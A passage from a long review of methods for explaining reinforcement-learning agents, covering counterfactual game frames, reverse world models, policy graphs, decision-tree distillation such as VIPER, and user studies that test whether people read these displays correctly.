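The first term penalises distance, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more probable. Raising P(a′) from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the second term by ln 8, or about 2.1, so the change reduces the total only if it adds less than 2.1 to the squared distance. Olson and colleagues trained the compression so that points between familiar ones also correspond to realistic activity, which helps keep the frame plausible.

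A generator can leave out a small object, such as a bullet, and still reproduce nearly the whole frame, because the object covers so few pixels. During training, Olson and colleagues therefore ignored errors that were already tiny, so that small errors across thousands of background pixels would not outweigh the error from a missing bullet.

Thirty people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, altered frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified generator 1.93. Olson and colleagues found no significant difference between the real and altered frames, but their averages differed by almost a point, so the result is not good evidence that people found them equally convincing.

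The researchers then tested whether the images could help people identify a flawed agent. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it, and both scored about the same. Sixty people without machine learning expertise watched the two agents play. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunction and asked which one it was and what it couldn't see. Participants then studied ten frames from each agent, each beside a changed version with the differences highlighted, and answered again. For half of the participants, the generator produced the changed version. The others saw a real frame instead, the closest match to the original that the program could find in 25 million steps of play where the agent took a different action.

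| Changed version | Correct agent, before | Correct agent, after | Correct flaw, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frame | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frame from another moment | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the flaw before seeing the changed frames. This is stronger evidence than the hint-pixel survey because a comparison group saw real frames instead. Both groups answered twice, and only the group shown changed frames improved. Real frames contain no drawing errors, but they often differed from the original in so many ways that people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

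Participants had help beyond the generated frames. Before the final question, they saw a chart of their own answers about which objects each agent paid attention to, and several said it had influenced them. Olson and colleagues had also adjusted the generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see, so differences between the two sets of images came from the generator as well as the agents.

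### Do the images really change the action?

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, ran the agents on altered images to check whether they took the intended actions. Images made with Olson and colleagues' method produced the intended action in 18% of cases for the normal Space Invaders agent and 17% for the flawed one. The game has six actions, so an image that led to a random action would succeed about 17% of the time. The test may be too harsh, because these agents need four successive frames and the researchers repeated the altered frame four times, which removed all movement. Even so, most of Olson and colleagues' participants seem to have identified the flawed agent from images that usually failed to produce the actions given in their captions. They identified it because its ship never moved in any of the images.

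Huber and colleagues' own method adapts StarGAN, a program for changing photographs from one category to another. They categorize frames by the agent's action, such as going left or right, and a generator learns to convert frames between categories. A second network learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator learns to make frames that the second network classifies as real and for which it predicts the desired action.

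Nothing so far would stop the generator from rearranging the whole maze. Training therefore also converts each altered frame back to the original action and penalises any difference from the original frame:

‖s − G(G(s,a′),a)‖₁

This is the sum of absolute differences between pixels. If the generator needlessly moves a pellet, it has to put the pellet back exactly where it was, so such changes tend to increase its overall loss.

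The new images led to the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases for three Pac-Man agents, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. For the Space Invaders agents, the figures were 70% and 53%. The remaining failures are understandable because the generator learns only from a network that imitates the agent's choices, not from the agent itself. For one Pac-Man agent, the success rate fell from 59% to 45% when Huber and colleagues did not remove duplicate frames or balance the actions in the training data.

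### Choosing a player for points or for survival

Huber and colleagues then studied whether the images helped people understand and choose between the three Pac-Man agents. One agent had trained on the normal score and chased edible ghosts, another earned rewards only for power pellets, and the third earned a small reward for every step it survived. After exclusions, 30 people saw only the original frames, 28 also saw images made with the older method, and 23 also saw the new images. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected the five frames per agent that everyone saw. In the last two groups, a slider under each frame gradually turned it into the altered version.

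In the first task, participants chose at most two objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They scored one point for each of the three agents if they chose its main object and no wrong one, so the maximum score was 3.

The second task tested trust. For each pair of agents, participants chose which one should play on their behalf to earn more points, and which one should play to survive longer. Huber and colleagues left out one of the six questions because two agents survived for almost the same time. The correct answers came from these averages over 50 games:

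| Agent | Score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Chases edible ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Seeks power pellets | 1,488 | 696 |
| Avoids ghosts | 944 | 6,490 |

People shown the new altered images scored 1.65 on understanding, compared with 0.8 for people shown no altered images (p = 0.001) and 1.18 for people shown the older ones (p = 0.038). But the groups did not differ significantly on the trust task. If anything, people shown the new images chose slightly worse than people shown no altered images (p = 0.852 in a test for improvement).

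The task required people to understand how Pac-Man is scored as well as how the agents behave. The third agent, which avoids ghosts, survives about nine times as long as the one that chases them but earns less than half as many points. Huber and colleagues suggest that people often expect the longer-lived player to score more. Someone could therefore see correctly that the third agent avoids ghosts and still choose it for the wrong job. The task also measured only resolution.

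The new images did not make people more satisfied with the explanations either. After the first task, satisfaction averaged 3.77 out of 5 in the group without altered images, significantly higher than the 3.20 in the group with the older images. A test of whether satisfaction was higher with the new images than without altered images gave p = 0.996, which strongly suggests it was lower. Some participants complained about visual errors in the images.

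The gain in understanding is large, but the groups were not quite comparable. Each started with 30 people, and Huber and colleagues excluded seven from the group given the new images and none from the group without altered images. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered images, a rule that could apply only to people who had them. Removing careless participants mainly from one group may have raised its average.

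### What the scene should have been

The slider in that study showed an altered frame for an action the researchers had selected. But a person watching an agent fail usually has a particular action in mind and wants to know why the agent didn't take it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) built a display to answer this question.

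Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next scene from the current scene and an action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which predicts the scene that came before:

forward: P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)  and  reverse: P(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

Suppose a viewer expects a robot to collect milk from a cow, but the robot does something else. The forward model predicts the scene after the robot collects the milk. From that scene and the expected action, the reverse model generates an earlier scene in which the action would have made sense. If the generated earlier scene has a cow where the real scene has only grass, the robot probably didn't collect milk because the cow was missing.

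Singh and colleagues started from DreamerV3, a method that trains its forward model on stored sequences of images and actions. They reversed the sequences, paired each action with the scene that followed it, and trained a second model to predict the scene before the action. The two models learn at the same time from the same experience.

For the trial, researchers trained agents to make coffee in a small game world with odd recipes, so participants could not rely on common sense. They then changed something in each world so that the agent failed. All 70 participants watched four of these failures and saw four snapshots from each. For 37 of them, a generated image beside each snapshot showed the scene the agent would have needed. To explain each failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of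 being right.

| What had changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object was in a different place | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four failures | 65% | 27% |

The improvement was significant for every failure, and the two groups took about the same amount of time. People who had the images also reported a lower workload and more satisfaction, unlike the people in the Pac-Man study.

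They also reported more trust (p = 0.034), although both groups had watched the same agents fail every time. The extra trust can't reflect a difference in reliability, so this result resembles Display 1 in the worked example. But the questionnaire refers to "the tool", so some people may have rated the error report with its images instead of the agent.

Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging world so that any alteration would confuse it. The reverse model learned from the same world, so its images probably looked much like the original. Participants may simply have compared two pictures of the kitchen and spotted the difference. Showing a third group a picture of the unaltered kitchen would have tested whether the reverse model added anything. Singh and colleagues don't report whether the agents would have taken the expected action in the generated scenes, or whether participants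 could have used the images to fix the failures.

### When the generator is wrong

Both kinds of generated image rely on an additional network that can make mistakes, and viewers may blame the agent for them. Olson and colleagues show a Seaquest frame with two submarines, although the player always has just one, and report that shots in Space Invaders sometimes disappear. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man frame, made with their method, in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing. According to the caption, the agent would move left in this scene. A viewer could conclude that the agent's choice doesn't depend on Ms. Pac-Man's position, when the generator may have failed to draw her.

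An object that never changes can also mislead. Olson and colleagues' participants identified the flawed Space Invaders agent because its ship stayed still in the altered images. This clue was reliable only because the generator could move the ship for the normal agent. If a generator trained on Pong could not redraw the ball in a new place, the ball would stay still in every altered image, and a good agent would seem to ignore it. Comparing the images with those for a second agent, as the participants did, can reveal this problem if the same generator settings apply to both.

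Singh and colleagues note that the reverse world model may predict badly when the viewer's expected action leads to scenes the agent seldom visited in training. Those scenes include the unfamiliar situations in which people most need an explanation.

Running the agent on each altered image and discarding those where it doesn't take the action in the caption would remove many bad examples. Huber and colleagues don't mention doing this, so their participants may have studied a fair number of images with false captions. An impossible scene can also change an action, so the check would not remove the frame without Ms. Pac-Man if the agent really does choose left there. In an editable game such as those in ToyBox, removing the ghost from the game itself is safer, but someone then has to guess which object matters, which the generator was supposed to identify.

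Saulières found only five methods that produce counterfactual states, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that such methods have so far been used only in simplified settings such as Atari games and small grid worlds. In more complex scenes, a generator has to draw more and can make more mistakes, and viewers will have a harder time telling its mistakes from the agent's.

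## Can all of an agent's behaviour be drawn in one picture?

Clips and altered images each cover only a few moments. A picture of everything an agent does has to treat many situations as the same, since even one game of Pac-Man contains hundreds of different screens. Researchers have drawn maps that group situations by the network's internal activity, graphs that show counts of what the agent does in simplified situations, and decision trees that copy its choices with readable rules.

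### Maps of the network's internal states

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. For each game they recorded 120,000 states, along with the activity of the 512 neurons in the network's last hidden layer. This activity makes each state a point in 512-dimensional space. They reduced the 512 dimensions to 50, then used a program called t-SNE to arrange the points on a flat page.

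t-SNE converts the distances between states into probabilities that two states are neighbours. It does the same for the points on the page, where the probability is proportional to 1/(1 + d²) for two points a distance d apart, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. States that the network represents similarly end up close together, even if their screens look different. The axes have no meaning, and the distance between two far-apart groups means little.

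The result is a cloud of dots. People interpret it by colouring the dots and clicking on them to see the game screens they represent. Zahavy and colleagues coloured the dots by the agent's value estimates, by time, and by features such as the number of bricks left. In Breakout, three groups of dots were states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered these groups, it didn't leave until it had finished the tunnel. When they coloured the dots by time, they saw that late in the game the agent kept returning to the same states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern and hitting no bricks.

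In Pac-Man, the agent collected the four power pellets in a particular order and at about the same times, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a policy based on locations. A viewer could easily miss this in a few clips, because each would show a sensible move towards a pellet. Adding a pellet beside the agent's usual route, as Annasamy and Sycara did for another agent, would test the researchers' conclusion.

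Zahavy and colleagues also turned their maps into diagrams with 15 to 25 nodes. Each node stood for a group of states, and the arrows showed how often the agent moved from one group to another. To keep the diagrams legible, they left out arrows with a probability below 10%, though anyone looking for rare failures would want to see them.

### Counting what the agent does

A policy graph has similar nodes and arrows but doesn't require access to the network. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which builds on work by Hayes and Shah (2017). A person chooses a few facts that describe a situation, such as whether a ghost is near. A program then reduces each state the agent encounters to those facts and counts which actions the agent takes and what happens next.

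Suppose the recording of a Pac-Man agent covers ten steps over two lives:

- **First life:** clear, *eat pellets*, clear, *eat pellets*, ghost near, *flee*, clear, *eat pellets*, ghost near, *take power pellet*, ghosts edible, *chase*, clear, *eat pellets*, ghost near, *flee*, life lost.
- **Second life:** clear, *eat pellets*, ghost near, *take power pellet*, ghosts edible (the recording stops).

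The agent acts five times in a clear area, four times with a ghost near, and once with edible ghosts. Dividing each count by the total for its starting situation gives the arrows of the graph:

| From | Action | To | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Eat pellets | Clear | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Clear | Eat pellets | Ghost near | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Ghost near | Flee | Clear | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
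| Ghost near | Flee | Life lost | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Ghost near | Take power pellet | Ghosts edible | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Ghosts edible | Chase | Clear | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

A viewer can see that the agent takes a power pellet half the time when a ghost comes near, and that fleeing fails half the time. She can also trace each number back to the recorded steps, which matters because the failure rate for fleeing is based on only two attempts.

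The graph assumes that what happens next depends only on the current node. The maze has four power pellets, but this graph would still show a 50% chance of taking one after the agent had eaten them all. Adding the fact "a power pellet is left" would fix this but could double the number of nodes. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 nodes, so the person who chooses the facts largely decides whether the graph is readable and whether it is accurate. A program can choose them instead, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the resulting categories may depend on arbitrary thresholds that mean nothing to a reader.

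### From actions to intentions

An ordinary policy graph explains an action by the immediate situation, but people usually want to know its purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore let the user propose a desire, which consists of an action and the situations in which the agent would want to take it. Their follow-up, *Policy Graphs and Intention* (2025), defines the agent's intention in a state as the probability that it will fulfil the desire from there. The program computes this probability by adding up the probabilities of all paths through the graph that start from that state and end with the desired action in one of the chosen situations.

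Take the desire to chase a ghost while the ghosts are edible. In the graph above, the intention I satisfies

I(edible) = 1

I(ghost near) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × I(clear) + 0.25 × 0

I(clear) = 0.2 × I(clear) + 0.8 × I(ghost near)

The solution gives a 0.67 probability of a chase from both "clear" and "ghost near". When a ghost is near, taking a power pellet raises this probability to 1, while fleeing lowers it to 0.33 on average. This can explain why the agent takes the pellet.

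The viewer also sets a commitment threshold, below which the program doesn't attribute an intention. At 0.5, the program attributes to this agent an intention to chase ghosts in every situation except a lost life. At 0.8, it does so only once the ghosts are edible. A higher threshold makes each attribution more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. The viewer can then look at the unexplained situations and propose another desire.

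Calling this number an intention is risky because it measures what will probably happen, not what the agent is aiming for. In the example, the same calculation for losing a life gives 1 from every situation, since every life in that graph eventually ends. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have no explicit intentions, but argue that attributing them is useful if people can check the attribution. It is safer to read the number as a forecast that covers only the desires someone has proposed.

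### Summaries for teams of agents

Separate graphs for the members of a team don't show who works with whom. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies robots that each follow their own policy and observe only their own surroundings. It summarises a run with a Hasse diagram, which has a node for each task, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow wherever one task had to come before another. If robot 1 puts out a fire, robot 2 clears a path, and they then rescue a victim together, arrows lead from the fire and the path to the rescue. No arrow connects the fire and the path, because the robots' separate records don't establish which came first.

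For nine robots with seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 nodes and about 8 arrows, while a set of policy graphs had 534 nodes and 525 arrows. This comparison favours the diagrams, because each covers one run and the graphs covered 100. Each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so no single diagram described everything the team did.

In one study, 20 people used both the new summaries and policy graphs to answer questions such as whether one task must always precede another. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the new summaries significantly higher for completeness, but not for trust or on the other five scales. The researchers had converted the new summaries' diagrams into a table of who did what, a list of ordering rules and the three most frequent plans, so part of any benefit may come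 from that layout.

Another 21 people predicted what the robots would do using written answers to questions about when the robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. People made more correct predictions with answers that distinguished conditions that must hold from conditions that may need to hold than with answers derived from policy graphs. They also rated the former higher on all seven scales, including trust. Neither study varied how reliable the robots were, so the higher trust ratings can't show whether trust was better calibrated.

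### Copying an agent with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the agent's input, such as whether the ball's height is below 40, and each path through the questions ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a program that fits such a tree to a trained network.

In the first round, VIPER records the network's own play and fits a tree to it. In each later round, the latest tree plays, and the program looks up what the network would have done in every state the tree reached. It adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits a new tree. A tree trained only on the network's games would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. VIPER also picks examples for training in proportion to

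w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the value of following the network. If the network always takes the action with the highest value, this is the same gap between best and worst that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. The tree therefore spends more of its questions on states where a wrong move would be costly. To win every point in Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while a similar method without these weights needed 7,967.

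| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The tree for the cart has one question and two possible actions, so anyone can take in the whole policy. The Pong tree has 384 questions. A single move is still easy to follow because it takes at most 16 questions, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, because a person can't work through its deep trees unaided.

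*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents. Other later work tries to get better performance from smaller trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes finished trees and measures readability by the number of leaves, which is easy to compute but doesn't show whether a reader can predict anything from the tree.

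### Workspaces for asking questions

People don't have to read a large tree from top to bottom if a program can look up the relevant branches. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) describes PolicyExplainer, a program built to do this. Users start from an overview of the possible situations and the rewards the agent expects in them. They can then ask why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, or when it takes a given action. The program answers with conditions from a decision tree fitted to the agent's choices, such as a range for a patient's immune response.

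Mishra and colleagues tested the tool with people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, using a taxi agent, a box-stacking robot and an agent that recommends HIV drugs. They report that it promoted trust and understanding better than written explanations did. The tool needs inputs that people already understand, so the researchers left out games that agents play from pixels.

*Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, adapts the After-Action Review, which the US Army developed to learn from its operations. Their agent plays a strategy game built with the StarCraft 2 engine and makes up to 40 decisions in a match. The user picks a decision from a timeline of the match, writes down what she expects the agent to do, watches the replay, and describes what happened and why. She can then open the tree of possible futures that the agent computed before choosing.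 Unlike a fitted decision tree, this tree is part of how the agent decides.

In the worked scenario, the user finds that the agent gave itself a 98.7% chance of winning with one purchase and a 0.5% chance with another that differed by a single soldier. This is a convincing sign of a fault in the agent's predictions, but the user is fictional, and the paper doesn't report a trial of the new tool. The researchers say a simpler version helped people find more faults in earlier studies, but participants in those studies examined decisions that the researchers had already selected. The studies therefore can't show whether people would pick the right decision out of 40.

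### How closely does a copy have to agree?

Answers from a fitted tree describe the agent only if the tree is faithful to it. Fidelity is usually measured as the share of steps in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. If a tree agrees with an agent in 95% of steps and its disagreements are independent, the chance that it agrees throughout a 100-step episode is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. It would have to agree in 99.95% of steps to have a 95% chance of agreeing throughout.

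Errors are unlikely to be independent. A tree might copy the agent perfectly in familiar mazes and badly in new ones, and an average accuracy of 95% would not show the difference. Some errors are harmless, such as choosing "left" when "up-left" has the same effect, while others end the game.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show how misleading average agreement between policies can be. The best policy walks left and turns down at one spot, where it earns, say, 300 points. A copy that always walks left differs from it only at that spot, but misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, yet earns just under 300 points at the other end.

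In real games too, how often a copy agrees with an agent can be a poor guide to how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple statistical copy of a Ms. Pac-Man agent that agreed with it 82.9% of the time but played badly. A tree fitted to an agent for Road Runner, another Atari game, agreed only 54.7% of the time but played better than the agent. High agreement can also be trivial to achieve. In *ReShap* (2026), one agent for each of these games chose a single action throughout the recordings, so a copy that always repeated that action would agree perfectly.

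VIPER's weighting helps the tree avoid serious errors but, like HIGHLIGHTS, puts little emphasis on dangers that the network hasn't learned. A tree also can't show that an agent depends on something missing from the tree's inputs. The Pong network plays from images, but its tree receives only measurements of the ball and the player's own paddle. If the network relied on the opponent's paddle, as the Pong agents described earlier did, the tree couldn't show it.

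A better check compares the copy and the original on the outcome that matters. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to the policies of simulated drones, with 97.9% agreement. If its errors were independent, such a tree would have only a 1.4% chance of matching its drone through 200 steps. Even so, when a program used the trees to estimate the probability of a collision and other outcomes, its estimates differed by less than 0.6 percentage points from the results of running the original networks. Each tree contains about 1,800 questions, which is manageable for a checking program but too many for a human reader.

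### Should the tree replace the network?

If the tree itself controls the system, people can read exactly what runs. They can also check the tree and repair it. Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for situations in which their simplified Pong tree would lose, and it found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen. They added a single question to the tree and then proved that the new version never loses. The network didn't fail in that situation, so the fault was in the copy, but without a similar proof for the network they couldn't know whether it had faults of its own.

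*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) gives the strongest example of a successful replacement. The original network prevents overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections. A tree with 199 nodes chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states, but it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better partly because the network was not fully trained and sometimes picked at random between similarly likely actions. Making the network always take its preferred action would test how much of the difference comes from these random choices.

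The same tree would be a poor explanation of the network because it relied mainly on how the grid was connected, whereas the network relied mainly on how heavily the power lines were loaded. An engineer who used the tree to predict when the network would fail could watch the wrong measurements. This mismatch doesn't matter if the tree is in control, but Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that its rules may work badly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. In one trial, the tree briefly drove a line to more than 120% of its limit.

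Replacement has worked best on small problems with meaningful inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), for example, matched a network with a shallow tree on a standard pendulum task. Its tree for the half-cheetah task earned about 4% less reward than the network and still had nearly 10,000 nodes, so replacing that network would have reduced performance without producing anything a person could read. For an agent that plays from raw images, somebody also has to supply the measurements used in the tree's questions.

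Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues consider agents that outsiders can't look inside, alter or replace. A policy graph can still help, because it requires only observations of the agent's behaviour. But someone who can choose what to run, and has a small tree that performs as well as the network in realistic tests, has little reason to keep the network and use the tree only to explain it.

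## How often do people read these displays correctly?

To measure how often people read a display correctly, researchers need to know something about the agent that the viewer has to work out. They usually build this fact into the agent. They can train the agent on a reward they chose, so that they know its goal, or give it a fault, as with the hint pixels in Breakout or the hidden ship in Space Invaders. They can also attack an agent until it becomes unsafe and compare it with a protected copy.

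The answer key used to score viewers can itself be wrong, for example when it is based on the agent's reward. The CoinRun agents were rewarded for getting the coin but were heading for the end of the level, so a viewer who correctly said this would be marked wrong.

Few researchers run such tests. Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and found only 16 with user studies, according to Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. Many of the studies that do involve people ask only whether they found an explanation clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose questions with checkable answers instead:

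| Question for the viewer | Source of the right answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | The agent's policy | Can be easy to guess, and one move says little about a long game |
| What is its overall goal? | The reward used in training | Requires several agents, each trained on a different reward |
| What is it trying to do in the next few moves? | A researcher's judgement | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
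| What change would make it act differently? | The policy, run on the changed situation | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

Suggested measures for people who work alongside an agent are the team's score, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the task takes. But a team can score well without any explanation, and answering times are noisy.

Each question rules out some displays. If people have to predict the next move, the display can't show it. If they have to find the change that would alter a move, a counterfactual image shows them the answer. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, or only a sentence naming the agent's next action. They want explanations judged by whether they change what people do, but a misleading explanation can do that too, so the answer key is the more important part of their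 proposal.

### Naming a Pac-Man agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with the same algorithm and different rewards. The first earned a point for each dot, and the second earned a point for each power pellet and each edible ghost. The third earned half a point for every step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every step, so it did best by dying quickly.

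The researchers took 20 game screens and produced an explanation of each one for each agent. Because every screen appeared with all four agents, the screen alone couldn't give away the goal. They then showed 100 people four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did after a similar situation in training;
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the reward it expected at each of the next 40 steps;
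- a sentence naming its next action;
- a SARFA heat map for that action.

Each participant answered four questions about each kind of display, choosing from the four goals. That gave 400 answers per display, and guessing would get about 100 of them right. The last row of the table shows the expected results for 100 people who guess every answer.

| Display | Right answers out of 400 | People with at least one right | People with three or four right |
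|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar situations | 213 | 91 | 44 |
| Reward forecasts | 140 | 87 | 9 |
| Sentence on the next action | 115 | 72 | 8 |
| SARFA heat maps | 91 | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 100 | 68 | 5 |

If participants were guessing, the totals would typically vary by about 9 in either direction. The result for the heat maps therefore looks like guessing, and the result for the sentence is only a little better. No participant got more than 9 of the 16 questions right, and at least one got only one right.

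People shown the reward forecasts clearly did better than guessing, but mostly because of one goal. Only the agent whose goal was to die expected negative rewards, so a minus sign identified it. People named this goal correctly about 50 times out of 100, which accounts for 25 of the 40 correct answers beyond what guessing would give. For the other three goals, they were right about 90 times out of 300. Someone who looked for the minus sign and otherwise guessed among the other three goals would have done better, getting all 100 questions about the dying agent and a third of the other 300 right, for a total of 200.

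The forecasts contained enough information to separate the other goals as well. The forecast for an agent rewarded for survival shows a steady half point per step, while the forecast for one rewarded for pellets and ghosts shows occasional whole points. But to tell the goals apart, a viewer has to know the reward rules and work out what each would look like on a chart. Several participants said the explanations or the task confused them.

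People shown the sentence on the next action also did well on one goal. They recognised the agent whose goal was to survive about 46% of the time, and did no better than chance on the other goals. But they also chose "survive" more than any other answer, 144 times out of 400 (36%). Someone who chose it that often regardless of the agent would recognise the surviving agent about 36% of the time, so a good part of this success probably comes from a habit of assuming that agents want to live.

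With the heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. That may be true, but random guessing would also make the most common answer wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The test was also hard for SARFA, whose maps had helped chess players find a single move rather than a long-term goal.

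People read the clips most accurately because they could see the agent pursue its goal, though they still confused goals that produce similar play. For the agent whose goal was to eat dots, 46 answers were "pellets and ghosts" and 41 were "dots", since any agent that moves through the maze eats dots on the way. More surprisingly, in 21 of the 100 answers about the agent whose goal was to die, people said it was trying to survive. No group in the study watched ordinary footage of the agents, so the results support showing people behaviour but don't show that choosing clips by similarity helps.

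### Confidence and ratings

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, from very unconfident to very confident. The next table compares answers given at the two highest confidence levels with all the others.

| Display | Confident answers out of 400 | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar situations | 271 | 57% | 46% |
| Reward forecasts | 180 | 37% | 34% |
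| Sentence on the next action | 220 | 28% | 30% |
| SARFA heat maps | 188 | 24% | 22% |

Confidence was more than weakly related to correctness only for the clips, and even there 43% of the confident answers were wrong. People were confident more often with the sentence than with the forecasts, although they were right less often. They were also slightly more confident with the heat maps than with the forecasts, despite giving 49 fewer right answers. Using confidence to decide when to act on a reading of a heat map would have worked hardly better than choosing at random.

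After finishing with each display, participants rated it from 1 to 5. These ratings would have misled a researcher who collected nothing else:

| Display | Ease of identifying the goal | Help in understanding the goal | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar situations | 3.23 | 3.56 | 53% |
| Sentence on the next action | 3.06 | 3.50 | 29% |
| SARFA heat maps | 2.72 | 3.23 | 23% |
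| Reward forecasts | 2.61 | 3.01 | 35% |

People rated the sentence almost as helpful as the clips for understanding the goal, but they gave barely more right answers with it than they would have by guessing. They rated the forecasts worst on both questions, but their answers with forecasts were the second most accurate. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people seem to have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the agent. The forecasts were hard to read, and people noticed the difficulty more than the help. Ratings can still show which displays people would be willing to use, which matters when looking at them is optional.

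### Telling safe agents from unsafe ones

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) created a known correct answer by attacking an agent that had learned to steer to a target without hitting obstacles. At moments of high risk, an attacking program replaced the agent's actions with harmful ones. In a protected version, which was the safe one by design, a second program estimated the danger of each action and substituted a safer one when the estimate passed a limit. The researchers built three protected versions with different safety methods.

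The xSRL display is a policy graph with two numbers at each node, one for the reward the agent can expect and one for the risk of breaking a safety rule. Labels on the arrows show whether the agent acted to complete its task or to stay safe. The researchers compared xSRL with the graph alone and with the numbers alone. They recruited 270 people, 30 for each combination of display and safety method. Everyone first watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the target safely. Finally, they judged which of two agents was safer.

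| Display | Correct about unsafe agents | Correct about safe agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers for single moments | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph alone | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| xSRL (graph with numbers) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph helped people more than the numbers did, especially with unsafe agents. Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the two works best, but the evidence for this is weak. On the unsafe agents, the combination did no better than the graph alone. On the safe agents, it led by 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. People who saw the graph alone also chose the safer agent slightly more often than people who saw both.

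With every display, people did worse on the unsafe agents, which most need checking. The researchers attribute this to the risk estimates, which visibly rose and fell as a protected agent avoided danger but stayed high for an unprotected one.

People's confidence again did not match their accuracy. On average, about 61% of those who saw only the numbers were confident in their choice of which agent was safer, compared with 50% of those who saw the graph and 54% of those who saw xSRL. Yet the numbers group was the least accurate. With one of the safety methods, only 12 of the group's 30 members picked the safer agent.

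These scores don't show how much the displays contributed, because everyone had a display and had also seen the videos. A person who remembered the unprotected agent failing could answer that it would fail without using the display. A person could also read the graph correctly and still be wrong about the agent, because for the protected agents, the action shown in the graph matched the agent's real action only 32% to 34% of the time.

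One published figure also needs correcting. The paper gives 40.2% for the graph with one of the safety methods, but its average for the three methods implies about 68%. The lower figure would suggest that people find the agent with that method unusually hard to understand from a graph.

### Predicting which way an agent will turn

People did much better in a test by Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Their program answers questions such as "why didn't the agent go up?" While the agent trains, the program also trains a separate network for each source of reward or penalty c. Each network learns how strongly its source affects a given move:

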